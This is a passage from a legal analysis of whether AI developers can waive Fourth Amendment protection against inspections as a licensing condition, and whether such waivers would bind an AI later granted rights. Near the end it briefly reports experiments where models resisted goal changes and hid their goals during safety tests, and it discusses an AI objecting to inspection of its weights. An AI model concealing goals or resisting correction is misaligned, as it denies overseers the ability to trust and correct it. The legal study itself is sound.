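The government would argue that advanced AI is such an industry. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that some of AI's risks are no longer hypothetical, since models have exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. With that evidence, an AI agency would start from a stronger position than Kansas did in the kennel case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas required proof that the kennel rules were really needed when the legislature adopted them, and the state had none.

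The government would also stress how easily a developer could hide evidence. In *Dewey*, the Court deferred to a Senate report's finding that mine operators could easily conceal hazards if warned in advance. A developer could delete test logs in minutes or copy a model to a computer that inspectors did not know about.

A recent case on lobster boats shows that the exception for closely regulated industries also covers trades that pose no catastrophic danger. In November 2025 the First Circuit upheld Maine's rule requiring continuous trackers on the boats (Bloomberg Government, *Maine's Lobster Boat Tracking Regulation Upheld by Appeals Panel*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to review the case on October 5, 2026 (Whittle, *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*, 2026). That refusal sets no precedent, and Maine had objected in its *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that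 the fisherman's petition focused on a trespass argument he had never made to the First Circuit.

Developers have a good answer to the nuclear power remark, which was about new industries that had "the most carefully structured inspection program". Congress had given mines a detailed program. Inspectors had to visit every underground mine at least four times a year and every surface mine at least twice. Published standards told operators what inspectors would check. Inspectors could not force their way in, so if an operator refused entry, the government had to ask a court for an order against future refusals. The operator could then ask the judge to protect sensitive information, and in an earlier case a court had ordered inspectors to keep a mine's trade secrets confidential.

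AI developers face no comparable inspections. The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear way to check that developers follow their safety plans. Illinois requires audits, but independent third parties conduct them, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). At the federal level, HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes oversight that relies increasingly on existing powers and informal coordination. For example, BIS can send an "is informed" letter that imposes extra license requirements on one exporter, which gives the rest of the industry no reason to expect inspections.

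A license requirement alone would not fill this gap. In *Patel*, the hotel register case, the Supreme Court found that duties to hold a license, collect taxes, post rates and meet sanitary standards did not make hotels closely regulated. Business groups want courts to keep the exception for closely regulated industries narrow, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York*, a Second Circuit case, that the trial court had applied it too broadly.

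Developers can also argue that officials don't need to skip the warrant. In Kansas, an official could get one in 15 minutes. An AI agency with a neutral inspection schedule could get an administrative warrant *ex parte* and still arrive unannounced. The risk that a developer will delete evidence is therefore a better reason for surprise inspections than for warrant waivers. In an emergency, a separate exception allows officials to search without a warrant.

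Trade secrets are a weaker objection. *Dewey* treated them as a reason to control how inspectors work rather than to keep inspectors out. But a leak could harm an AI developer much more than it would a quarry, because a thief who copied the model weights would have the product itself.

Under the laws in force in December 2026, the developers have the better argument. A detailed licensing law modeled on the mining statute would make it a close question, especially if the law covered only the most capable models.

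### A blanket waiver

The broadest model clause reads:

> As a condition of this deployment license, the licensee waives all present and future objections to any search of its premises, records, computer systems and AI models by any government official, at any time and for any purpose, with or without a warrant.

A developer that signed such a waiver would give up the right to insist on a warrant, to have a neutral decision-maker review the government's demand before any penalty, and to complain afterward that a search went too far. In return, it would get permission to release a model, which a court might regard as either a government benefit or an ordinary liberty.

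That classification would hardly matter, because the waiver would fail any test that requires a real connection between it and the license. The waiver is not limited to the licensed model or to safety, so a tax investigator could rely on it. Even if AI development were closely regulated, a warrantless search under this clause would fail the third *Burger* criterion, which requires limits on inspectors' discretion. *Dewey* quotes an older rule that the Fourth Amendment's ordinary restrictions apply when Congress authorizes inspections without setting procedures for inspectors.

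The government could cite *Samson*, where the parole term was almost as broad, but that case concerned people serving criminal sentences. It could also cite *Hall*, where the Sixth Circuit enforced a child care provider's consent to a search of her whole house, but her form permitted only a "necessary and reasonable" investigation. The racetrack waiver in *Anobile* is the closest precedent on wording, and the Second Circuit refused to let it justify searches of workers' rooms.

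A court would very probably refuse to uphold an otherwise unreasonable search based on this clause. What would happen to the clause itself is harder to predict. A court might strike it down or read it as covering only lawful searches, as the Sixth Circuit did with Saginaw's form for vacant buildings. The clause's words "with or without a warrant" would make that narrower reading difficult.

### Scheduled tests at named premises

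A narrower deployment license could say:

> The licensee consents to government testing of the licensed model before release and once a year afterward, and to entry to the premises listed in Schedule 1 for that purpose. Tests will take place during business hours, on at least 14 days' written notice. Inspectors may examine the model and its safety test records. The agency may suspend this license if the licensee refuses a test.

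Here the developer gives up only the right to insist on a warrant for visits whose date, place and purpose it knows in advance. It receives the same benefit as under the blanket waiver, but the condition fits the purpose of licensing much more closely, because the tests are meant to detect the dangers that justify licensing.

A court would probably uphold the test before release, which is the most legally secure part of the inspection condition. In *See*, the Supreme Court declined to question programs that require inspection before a product goes on sale, and in *Herschfus*, the Sixth Circuit upheld a similar condition for rental houses.

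The annual tests are more vulnerable to challenge. By then the developer has customers and employees who depend on the license, so refusing would do more harm. Kansas also lost on consent at renewal. The notice period and limited purpose would still distinguish these tests from Kansas's surprise visits. A court would probably uphold them too, though confidence in that prediction is only moderate. The agency's power to suspend a license without a hearing weakens the case for them.

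Advance notice could let a developer present a safer version of the model than the one in use. The agency could reduce that risk without searching the building. It could record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the fingerprint of the version in use.

The list of premises could cause a practical problem because many developers rent computing power from cloud companies. A developer can admit inspectors to its own offices, but it generally cannot consent to a search of another company's data center. The cloud company would have to agree separately, or the test would have to take place somewhere the developer controls.

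### On-site review of exported chips

The third clause is for an export approval and resembles the agreement that BIS requires from validated end users:

> The data center operator agrees to let United States officials visit the site to check that it meets the conditions of this export approval, including limits on where the chips are and who may use them. The government may suspend the approval if the operator refuses a visit.

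The government's position is strong because nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations, and a visit can confirm that the chips are where the operator says they are. If the data center is abroad, the operator may also have no Fourth Amendment right to give up.

In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply when American drug agents, working with Mexican officials, searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without a warrant. He had already been arrested and transferred to the United States. Chief Justice William Rehnquist's opinion emphasized that the Amendment protects "the people", which he took to mean people who belong to the national community or have a sufficient connection to the country. Justice Anthony Kennedy joined the opinion but wrote separately that he gave no weight to that phrase. He relied instead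 on the difficulty of applying the warrant requirement abroad.

The dispute over the anti-prostitution pledge returned to the Supreme Court in 2020, this time raising the question of how foreign status affects the conditions government can place on benefits. The American organizations that had won in 2013 argued that the government could not impose the pledge on their foreign affiliates either. They lost 5–3, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court limits First Amendment rights of US companies' foreign affiliates* (2020).

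The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution, and that separately incorporated organizations are separate legal entities. The foreign affiliates therefore had no First Amendment right that the pledge requirement could violate. The same reasoning should apply to a foreign data center that agrees to inspection, so a constitutional challenge by its operator would almost certainly fail.

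The rule for foreigners may have exceptions. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Supreme Court let foreign prisoners at Guantanamo Bay challenge their detention. Midpage, a legal research service, summarizes the case as making constitutional protection abroad depend on objective factors and practical concerns. Unlike a commercial data center in Malaysia, however, Guantanamo was under United States control.

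If an American company set up a Malaysian subsidiary to run its data center, the 2020 ruling suggests that the subsidiary has no Fourth Amendment rights and cannot rely on its parent's. If the American company owns and runs the data center directly, it can object to an unreasonable search by American officials.

An American company probably could not demand a warrant for a search of its data center abroad. In 2008 the Second Circuit upheld a warrantless search of an American citizen's home in Kenya, holding that searches of Americans abroad must be reasonable but do not require a warrant. The company would therefore give up less by signing the export clause than by agreeing to inspections of a data center in Virginia. The clause would probably be valid, although inspectors would still have to act reasonably.

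A foreign company that runs a data center in Virginia has a substantial connection to the United States, so it could probably assert Fourth Amendment rights there. The export clause would then need the same justification as a clause for an American operator.

The operator's signed consent to inspection is useful abroad even if the operator has no constitutional protection to give up. American officials generally need the host government's permission to inspect, which the operator cannot give. But signing puts the operator on notice that BIS can stop future chip shipments if it turns inspectors away.

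### Monitoring on a government-owned computer

The last clause is for researchers and companies that use a public supercomputer:

> The user consents to monitoring and recording of all its activity on this government-owned system, including the programs it runs and the files it stores here, to check compliance with the terms of use. This consent does not cover the user's own premises, devices or other accounts.

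The user gives up privacy in its work on the machine, including any unreleased model it trains there. In return, it gets to use expensive public property. The monitoring covers only that property, so this clause has the closest fit of the four.

The Supreme Court took a similar view of government equipment in *City of Ontario v. Quon* (2010). A California city had reviewed text messages on a police officer's city-issued pager to find out whether its monthly limit on messages was too low. The Court assumed that the officer had some expectation of privacy but upheld the review because it had a legitimate work-related purpose and was not too intrusive. An outside researcher is not a city employee but would have signed a clearer warning than many employees receive.

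The main risk is vague wording. In the law review note *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) found courts divided on whether people consent to searches by accepting a computing company's terms of service. One federal court treated a policy as consent if it made clear that the company would actively assist law enforcement, but not if it mentioned law enforcement only in passing. An agency that intends to pass monitoring records to prosecutors should therefore tell users, which the model clause does not do.

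A court would almost certainly uphold monitoring for compliance with the terms of use. That outcome would be less certain if the agency used the clause to collect evidence for unrelated criminal cases.

### What a company cannot waive for its customers

A data center may hold files from thousands of businesses and individuals who never saw its license. *Chatrie v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) decided on June 29, 2026, gave those customers a stronger claim to privacy. Police investigating a 2019 credit union robbery in Virginia had obtained Google's location records for phones near the scene. Google first produced anonymous data on 19 users and eventually identified three, including Okello Chatrie.

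The government argued that Chatrie had lost his privacy by sharing his location with Google. It relied on the third-party doctrine, under which people often lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. The doctrine dates from cases about bank records and dialed phone numbers. The Court refused to apply it and compared the location records to emails, documents and photographs that a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers.

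The holding covers only phone location records. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026), a law firm's client alert, says that the reasoning lays the groundwork for protecting other personal data in the cloud, but that how far it extends is unsettled. A person's private conversations with a chatbot seem to resemble emails at least as much as location records do. A company's training data is a harder case because the Court was discussing individuals and their phones, though businesses also have Fourth Amendment rights.

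If customers have their own right to privacy in these files, the operator should not be able to sign it away. The Supreme Court held in *Stoner v. California* (1964) that a hotel clerk could not consent to a police search of a guest's room. The government could respond that people who share property take the risk that someone else will permit a search, as the owner of the shared duffel bag did. But the largest cloud companies promise to limit their access to customers' files. Lu explains that in *United States v. Warshak*, the Sixth Circuit held that customers could expect privacy in their emails even though the provider's terms allowed it some access.

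Inspectors can still learn a good deal without reading customers' files. Lu distinguishes content from records of how much computing power a customer bought, when the customer used it and how the customer paid. Customers probably still have no Fourth Amendment protection for those records, because the operator keeps them for ordinary business purposes. *Chatrie* did not overrule the older cases that support this view. Inspectors on site could therefore check chip counts and usage logs with less legal risk than training data or chatbot conversations.

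The government could not easily avoid the problem by making the operator search the files instead. A private company that searches on the government's behalf can become a government agent, subject to the Fourth Amendment. The Sixth Circuit found that Google was not a government agent when it scanned files for child sexual abuse images, because federal law required it to report any it found but did not require it to search. The government could not use that defense for a license that required a data center to scan customers' training runs, and it might not be able to use it for a law that required private auditors to read customer files.

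Sometimes the operator cannot read the files. Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer confidential computing, which uses isolated hardware to hide data even from the operator while the computer is processing it. To inspect that data, the government might have to make the operator build a way around its own security. Lu argues that forcing a company to write such code would violate the First Amendment's protection against compelled speech. That argument is less settled than the customers' Fourth Amendment claim.

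A customer may have trouble using these rights because it may never learn that inspectors read its files. The developer generally cannot object on the customer's behalf, since Fourth Amendment rights are personal. WilmerHale notes that a federal statute also requires a warrant for stored content, and an agency could not repeal that requirement by adding a waiver to a license form. A careful agency would exclude customer content from the clause instead of relying on customers to sue.

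Export regulators have made some allowance for this problem. Applicants for the "national" data center status that BIS created in 2025 had to list their current and potential customers, unless a law prohibited it.

### Ways to make a clause safer

A waiver clause is easier to defend if it limits inspection to a named model and to specified records, premises and hours. The agency loses little by accepting those limits, since it can seek a warrant if it finds reason to look elsewhere. The clause should also name the laws that inspectors are enforcing, to avoid the "any law" problem in Billings.

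**Notice in place of consent.** A license clause that only gives notice of inspections could make an early lawsuit harder, as the falconry case showed. It is a better fit for an agency that is confident its statute justifies the searches than for one that needs the licensee's signed consent to justify them.

Requiring a warrant when a company refuses inspection is the change that does the most to protect both sides. Federal workplace inspectors already follow such a procedure. If an employer refuses entry, the inspector leaves and the agency can apply for a warrant. OSHA (1980), the federal workplace safety agency, did not have to hold a public hearing when it amended its regulation on refusals, because the regulation was not a safety standard. An AI agency that already had the power to inspect could probably adopt a similar rule without new legislation.

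The government could instead seek a court order like the one in the mining law. The operator could then argue for special protection of trade secrets or raise other objections before the inspection, but the government would lose the element of surprise. An *ex parte* warrant would preserve surprise but give the developer no chance to be heard first. In either case, the agency could require the developer to preserve its records while a judge considers the request. That would address much of the concern about deletion, though a developer willing to destroy evidence might ignore the requirement.

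An agency could provide the neutral review that *Patel* requires by having an independent hearing officer decide objections before the agency suspends a license. It should keep a narrow exception for emergencies, such as when there is strong evidence that someone is about to steal a dangerous model.

A revised deployment license could combine these choices:

> The licensee acknowledges that section 12 authorizes inspection of the licensed model and its safety test records at the premises listed in Schedule 1. If the licensee refuses entry, inspectors will leave and may apply for an administrative warrant. The licensee must preserve the listed records until a judge decides. The agency may suspend this license for a refused inspection only if the licensee defies a warrant, and only after a hearing before an independent officer. Inspectors may not read customers' or users' content under this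 clause.

A developer would have difficulty challenging this wording as an unconstitutional condition because the wording does not waive any right to a warrant or a hearing. The developer could still challenge section 12 itself, and the agency would have to defend that section without relying on the developer's signature.

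## Would a developer's waiver bind an AI later recognized as having rights?

An AI system has no rights against searches today. American law treats it as something people own and use, although AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) notes that its exact category, such as product or service, is unsettled. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) found no court that had recognized an AI as a legal person. The one possible exception among governments was Saudi Arabia, which announced in 2017 that it had made a robot named Sophia a citizen but never released documents to prove it.

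### State laws against AI personhood

Four states had passed laws on the question by September 2026, and no fifth appears to have joined them by December.

| State | Year | What the law does |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | Provides that AI "shall not be granted personhood" in the state |
| North Dakota | 2023 | Gives a general definition of "person" for state statutes |
| Utah | 2024 | Forbids state courts, the legislature, and state and local rulemaking bodies to grant or recognize legal personhood in AI |
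| Tennessee | 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the word "person" in the state code |

AI Frontiers counts all four state laws as bans, but only Idaho's and Utah's forbid recognition outright. Liebman explains that North Dakota's lawmakers replaced a ban with a definition before they passed the bill. Tennessee's law also only defines a word. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June, but FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *HB 849* shows that the companion bill had become law in April.

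Similar bills in other states have so far failed to become law. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after April 21. An Ohio bill would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from personhood, but *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* (Trau, 2026) reported on November 9 that the state was unlikely to pass any AI regulation before its lawmakers' December deadline. A Kentucky legislator announced a similar bill in September, according to *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026).

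These laws would have limited effect on a federal right against unreasonable searches. The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) chapter defines personhood as rights and obligations "under the laws of this state", and no state statute can stop the U.S. Supreme Court from extending the Fourth Amendment or Congress from creating a federal right. Idaho's law could still cause a procedural problem because the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) section is in the chapter on who may be a party to a civil lawsuit. Federal courts often look to state law to decide whether an unfamiliar kind of party can sue in its own name, so an AI in Idaho might hold a federal right but need someone else to bring its case.

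Utah's ban may not last. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brings cases on behalf of animals, sued in January 2025. According to Davis's *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, the group argues that the legislature violated the state constitution by dictating legal conclusions to judges. The Regulatory Review reported in June 2026 that the case was still pending.

### What a developer gives up today

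A developer that signs a consent clause today waives only its own objections to a search, not the AI's. The unconstitutional conditions doctrine does not yet protect the AI, because the AI has no constitutional rights to give up. The foreign affiliates in the 2020 case on the anti-prostitution pledge lost for the same reason.

Even if a developer signed "on behalf of the model and all its successors", the waiver would not bind the model, because the model is not yet a party that anyone can represent.

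### Recognition in the middle of a license

Suppose a federal agency grants a developer a ten-year license to deploy an AI system. In return, the developer consents to unannounced inspection of "its premises, records and AI models". In the third year of the license, the U.S. Supreme Court holds that certain AI systems, including this one, can object in their own names to unreasonable searches.

In June of year four, inspectors arrive without a warrant, and the developer's compliance officer lets them in. They walk through the offices and read the safety reports. Then they copy the model's weights and record its internal computations while it answers questions. The AI learns what they are doing and objects.

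Searching the offices and reports mainly concerns the developer's rights. The dispute is over searching the weights and internal computations, because that is a search of the AI itself. The developer's earlier waiver matters only if the government has no warrant or other justification for that search.

The answer could change if Congress, rather than the Court, had recognized the right. A statute could specify what happens to existing licenses, and courts would ordinarily follow it. The unconstitutional conditions doctrine would not help an AI whose right came only from a statute, since the doctrine protects constitutional rights.

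Recognition could also affect copies that officials made earlier. If the agency copied the weights in year two, it violated no right of the AI's at the time, but the AI could object if the agency ran new tests on that copy in year four. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that FBI agents needed a warrant to screen boxes of films, even though they had lawfully received them from a company that got them by mistake. The AI could argue that lawful possession of the weights likewise does not permit every later examination.

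### Shared authority

The government might first argue that the developer shares control of the AI and so can consent for both of them. In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), police arrested a bank robbery suspect in the front yard of the house where he lived. Gayle Graff, who shared a bedroom with him, let them search the room, and they found $4,995 in the closet. The Supreme Court held that when people share authority over a place, one of them can consent to a search and that consent is valid against another who is absent.

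Common authority depends on mutual use of the property by people who generally have joint access or control for most purposes, and ownership alone does not establish it. The Court respected common authority because each occupant can admit visitors in their own right and the others have accepted the risk that one of them will.

The developer has more access to the model than Graff had to the closet. Its engineers can read, copy and change the weights. If the recognized AI and the developer's staff both used the same storage on the developer's servers, *Matlock* might well cover a search of the files stored there.

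But the AI did not accept any risk by sharing, because it did not choose the developer or the servers. Mutual use also does not fit a search of the AI itself. Graff could consent to a search of the bedroom closet, but not to a blood test of the man who shared the room. The government could argue that weights are more like a file than a body, since a developer can inspect them without causing pain or injury. A court might accept that the intrusion is therefore minor, but this would not show that the developer has authority to permit it. A surgeon's access to a patient, for example, does not include authority to let the police search the patient.

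*Georgia v. Randolph* (2006) would help an AI that objects when the search takes place. Janet Randolph invited police into the family home to look for evidence of her husband's drug use, but he was there and refused. The Supreme Court held that her consent could not justify the search against him. If a wife's invitation at the door cannot override her husband's refusal, a waiver that a developer signed more than three years earlier should have even less force against an AI that objects.

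The rule is narrow, however. It does not protect someone asleep in the next room, because police do not have to wake them and ask. In *Fernandez v. California* (2014), the Court upheld a search to which a man had objected. Police had lawfully arrested him and taken him away, then returned about an hour later and obtained consent from the woman who lived with him.

Applying these distinctions to software would be awkward. A model stored on a disk but not running might be like the sleeping occupant, although the disk contains what officials want to search. A developer could also pause the model before inspectors arrived. The Court in *Randolph* warned against police removing a potential objector to avoid an objection, so a pause at the agency's request would look suspicious, while a scheduled maintenance pause might not. If a thousand copies were running and only some objected, a court would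 first have to decide whether the rights-holder was each copy or the model as a whole.

### The owner's consent for someone else's space

The AI's lawyers would prefer to compare the developer to a landlord. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), a landlord smelled whiskey mash at a house he had rented out and called the police. Officers climbed in through a window with his permission and found a distillery. The Supreme Court held that the landlord's permission did not justify the search, because otherwise tenants' privacy would depend on their landlords' discretion.

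*Stoner*, the hotel case, applies the same principle to someone who often has good reason to enter. A guest expects maids and repair workers to come in to do their jobs, but the night clerk still cannot let the police in. Similarly, a developer's engineers may need access to a model's weights to fix faults, but it would not follow that the developer could give government inspectors access to the weights for any purpose.

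This comparison supports the AI on ownership, but it assumes a separate space to occupy. Chapman had rented a house, and Stoner had a hotel room. An AI has no lease, and officials who examine its weights are not entering a room where it lives. The government could argue that no one ever gave the AI exclusive possession of anything. The better answer is that an adult does not need a lease to object to a search of their own person. Whether courts would treat weights as the AI's person depends on what right they had recognized in year three.

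*Stoner* also allows consent through an agent. The government could argue that the developer signed as the AI's agent. But an agent normally gets its authority from the person it represents, and the AI had given the developer none. In year one, the developer was seeking a license for its own business.

### A guardian's consent

The comparison with a guardian fits a search of the AI itself better than the others do. Parents can let police search a young child's bedroom and can consent to a medical examination of the child. In *Randolph*, the Supreme Court mentioned parent and child as an example of a household with a recognized hierarchy, unlike one that adults share on equal terms.

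If the decision in year three treated AI systems as wards who could not manage their own legal affairs, a guardian would have to decide for them. Inspectors might then need the guardian's consent rather than the AI's. The guardian could have good reasons to consent. For example, an inspection might reveal that an intruder had tampered with the weights.

The developer's old signature would still be weak evidence of a guardian's consent. The developer was not a guardian when it signed, because there was no ward. It also had a conflict of interest, since a guardian is supposed to act for the ward and the developer wanted the license whether or not the searches were good for the AI.

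A court might also want an independent check on the guardian's consent. In *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), a case about parents who committed their children to state mental hospitals, the Supreme Court gave the parents substantial authority but required a neutral factfinder, who could be a doctor rather than a judge, to review each admission. By analogy, a court might accept a guardian's consent to a particular inspection after independent review but reject a commitment to unlimited inspections for ten years.

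### Can anyone waive a right before having it?

The standard definition of a waiver comes from *Johnson v. Zerbst* (1938), a case about two marines who were convicted of passing counterfeit bills at a trial where they had no lawyer. The Supreme Court defined waiver as the intentional giving up of a known right, and held that a court cannot convict a federal defendant who has no lawyer unless it finds that the defendant waived the right to one.

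That definition would settle the example in the AI's favor, because in year one there was no right for it to know about or intentionally give up. The Supreme Court came close to saying so in *Halbert v. Michigan* (2005). Michigan argued that a defendant who had pleaded no contest had waived the right to a free lawyer for his appeal. The Court rejected the argument, partly because the law at the time of his plea recognized no such right.

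But *Schneckloth*, the roadside search case, held that the *Zerbst* standard applies mainly to rights that protect a fair trial, not to consent searches. Consent to a search only has to be voluntary, so the government could argue that the AI's ignorance of a future right does not invalidate the consent.

The argument fails because *Schneckloth* still requires somebody to consent. Joe Alcala may not have known he could refuse the search, but he told the officer to go ahead. The AI did nothing in year one that a court could call voluntary or involuntary. The choice between the two standards would matter only if inspectors asked the AI directly in year four. Under *Schneckloth* they might not have to tell it that it could refuse, while under *Zerbst* they would have to show that it knew this.

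The government's best precedent on changes in the law is *Brady v. United States* (1970). Robert Brady pleaded guilty to kidnapping under a statute that exposed defendants to the death penalty only if they went to trial. The Supreme Court later struck down that part of the statute, but it refused to undo his plea. People who make a bargain generally accept the risk that the law will change in their favor. That reasoning could hold the developer to its waiver after year three. It is harder to apply to the AI, which, unlike Brady, did not make the bargain itself.

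The government could also argue from property law. A buyer of land usually takes it subject to an existing right of way, even if the buyer never agreed to it. If the clause gave the agency something like a right of way through the model, the AI might have acquired control over itself subject to that right. No court has considered this theory. Its weakness is that it treats the AI as property to decide what rights the AI has.

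### The falconer's wife

Katherine Stavrianoudakis, the falconer's wife who had signed nothing, is the closest real plaintiff to the AI in the example. She claimed that the inspections violated her own rights as someone who lived with a falconer. According to Pacific Legal Foundation (2018), which represented the couple, she faced this threat to her rights from the state "simply by virtue of being married to a licensed falconer".

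The Ninth Circuit acknowledged in a footnote that she was in a different position from the licensed plaintiffs, but noted that neither side had specifically addressed her standing. Because it dismissed her claim for lack of standing, it never decided whether her husband's signature could count against her.

Between March of year three and June of year four, the AI would have much the same problem. It would have a right but no inspection to challenge, and it could not use the theory that worked for the licensed falconers because it had not signed the form. After the inspection, it could challenge the search.

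If an inspector had come to the Stavrianoudakis home, whether he could search it might have depended on who was there. Under *Matlock*, Peter's consent could have justified a search of the shared bedroom while Katherine was out. Under *Randolph*, she could probably have blocked that search by objecting in person, unless the state had a justification other than consent. California's rules required the licensee to be present, but not the licensee's family.

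The falconer's wife has a weaker case than the AI in two respects. She had agreed to share a bedroom with her husband and his bird, and the state wanted to inspect the bird's quarters rather than search her. Her case is stronger in that she already had Fourth Amendment rights when her husband signed, so nobody could argue that the state had no rights of hers to consider when it made the bargain.

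### What would happen to the clause?

A court could hold the whole clause void from year three, most likely if the clause treated the model and the developer's other property as inseparable, or if the agency would not have issued the license without access to the model. Inspectors could then no longer rely on the developer's consent to search its offices. The court would have little reason to go that far, since recognizing the AI's rights does not change the developer's position.

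More probably, the clause would continue to bind only the developer, assuming it was valid when the developer signed. Inspectors could use it to enter the developer's offices and read safety reports, but they would need a warrant or another legal basis to examine the AI. This follows from the ordinary rule that Fourth Amendment rights are personal. The developer could not use the AI's objection to keep inspectors away from the developer's own records, and the AI could not challenge a search that affected only the developer.

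Separating the developer's records from the AI's would be difficult in practice. A log of the model's answers might be the developer's business record and also a record of the AI's private activity, if a court recognized such a thing. Inspectors might also make honest mistakes about who could consent. In *Illinois v. Rodriguez* (1990), police entered an apartment with a woman who had a key and called it "our" apartment, although she had moved out weeks earlier. The Supreme Court held that such a search can be lawful if officers reasonably believed she had authority. But those officers were mistaken about facts, while an inspector who relied on the old clause more than a year after a published Supreme Court decision would be mistaken about the law and would have a poor excuse.

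The agency could instead seek a new agreement from the AI. Company law deals with a similar situation when founders sign contracts for a corporation before it legally exists. The corporation is generally not bound unless it later adopts the contract, while the founder who signed usually remains liable. An AI recognized in year three could similarly adopt the inspection clause, with the developer bound in the meantime. If the AI lacked the capacity to agree, a guardian without a stake in the license might agree on its behalf.

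Adoption would apply from the date of the new agreement and would not by itself make the earlier search lawful. It would also require an affirmative act by the AI or its guardian. A court should not infer agreement just because the model kept running after year three, since it may have had no way to stop.

If the AI refuses inspection, the developer's license still obliges it to provide access to its "AI models", but it may no longer be able to do so lawfully. If the agency could suspend the license for failure to provide access, it would be punishing the developer for the AI's objection and giving the developer a strong incentive to overcome that objection, perhaps by retraining or replacing the model.

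## Could an AI with search rights be required to accept inspection as a condition of operating?

An agency could try to avoid a conflict between a developer and its objecting AI by asking the AI itself to agree to inspection. Suppose the Supreme Court has held that some AI systems have Fourth Amendment rights, and Congress then bars those systems from running without a permit held in their own names. To get the permit and renew it each year, an AI must let officials examine its weights and record its internal computations while it works.

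No court has considered anything like this. A court would probably uphold limited inspections aimed at a real danger, because it could find them reasonable whether or not the AI agreed. It would find it harder to uphold a requirement of open-ended consent, since an AI's agreement may be poor evidence of a free choice.

### What refusing would cost

A falconer who rejects California's terms has to give up his birds, and a kennel owner may lose a business, but both can do something else. An AI that refuses may be unable to do anything, even argue that the condition is unlawful. Someone could restart it later from stored weights, but the developer may delete the weights of a model it cannot use.

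In *Turley*, the architects' case, the Supreme Court said that a waiver given under threat of a substantial economic sanction is not voluntary. By that reasoning, an AI that agrees to inspection in order to keep running has not agreed voluntarily. The government could answer that an AI that has never run loses nothing by staying off, so the permit is an offer rather than a threat. That answer is weaker for an AI already running when Congress introduced the requirement.

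### Consent that a developer trained

A developer that wants its AI to operate has a reason to make the AI consent to inspection. During training, it can reward the model for accepting inspection and penalize it for objecting. It can also train several versions and put forward only one that consents. When an official later asks for permission, nobody has to threaten the AI, because the developer has already trained or selected it to agree.

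Researchers who ask models about their own welfare have a similar problem. *The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the practice to a pastry chef asking "the croissant he baked if it's flaky". The philosopher Robert Long directs Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that works with Anthropic to interview its Claude models. He accepts that models' self-reports are doubtful evidence but thinks asking is still worthwhile. Neither source is about searches, but applied to a permit, they suggest that an AI's consent may reveal little beyond what its developer wanted, and that a refusal that goes against its training deserves more attention.

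The government could reply that people do not choose their upbringing either, and that someone whose parents taught her to trust the police can still validly let an officer in. It could also cite *Colorado v. Connelly* (1986), in which a man walked up to a Denver police officer and confessed to a murder. A psychiatrist testified that the man believed God's voice had ordered him to confess. The Supreme Court held that the confession was not involuntary in the constitutional sense, because the police had not coerced him. By analogy, even thorough training by a private developer would not invalidate an AI's consent.

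The AI's lawyers would answer that the government caused the training. If no AI may run without consenting to inspection, Congress has given every developer a reason to build AIs that consent. A court might treat the developer as the government's agent, as it could a cloud company that searched customers' files on the government's behalf. The comparison with upbringing is also weak, because parents rarely raise a child to give one particular answer that they will profit from.

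Officials could look for signs that the AI's agreement involves some judgment. A model that accepts a reasonable inspection but refuses one from someone without authority shows more judgment than a model that agrees to everything. Officials could also question a version of the model from before the developer trained it to consent.

Officials might try to examine the reasoning behind the AI's answer directly. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which considers how courts could review decisions that AI systems make for government, describes such systems as "mechanistically inspectable in ways that human brains are not". But examining an AI's reasoning would itself be a search, so officials would need a justification other than the AI's consent before they could find out whether that consent was genuine.

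The requirement would also hide refusals, because an AI that refused would never operate. That would speed up the downward ratchet in privacy expectations that the Ninth Circuit feared in *Scott*, the case of the Nevada defendant awaiting trial.

### Would it matter whether the consent was voluntary?

Many inspections would not depend on the AI's signed consent. A court that followed *Knights*, the probation case, would weigh the government's need for the inspection against the intrusion on the AI. If the need was great enough, the inspection would be lawful without consent, and the signature would show only that the AI knew about the inspections.

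The need for inspection could be considerable. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) cites experiments in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals or concealed those goals during safety tests. Questioning a model that might deceive its examiners is a poor substitute for inspecting its internals.

The intrusion is harder to assess. The AI might not notice officials copying its weights, but a recording of its internal computations could reveal options it considered and rejected, as well as what it said and did. No probation officer can read a probationer's thoughts, so the cases on home searches and urine tests provide only rough guidance. A judge who compared the recording to reading a mind might require a warrant that named a suspected fault, while one who compared it to a diagnostic log might require very little.

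If the inspection would be unreasonable without consent, the agency would have to rely on the AI's signed consent, so it would matter whether the AI gave it voluntarily. Under the approach in *Lebron*, the welfare drug-testing case, consent that the developer had trained the AI to give would do little to help the agency. But a court that followed *Hall*, the child care case, might enforce the signed consent.

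### Companies that needed permission to enter a state

Courts have dealt before with artificial persons that needed a government's permission to operate. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, a company chartered in one state generally needed another state's permission to do local business there. States argued that because they could exclude these companies, they could admit them on any terms. In 1906, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that argument and let Kentucky revoke the license of an insurance company that had moved a lawsuit from state to federal court.

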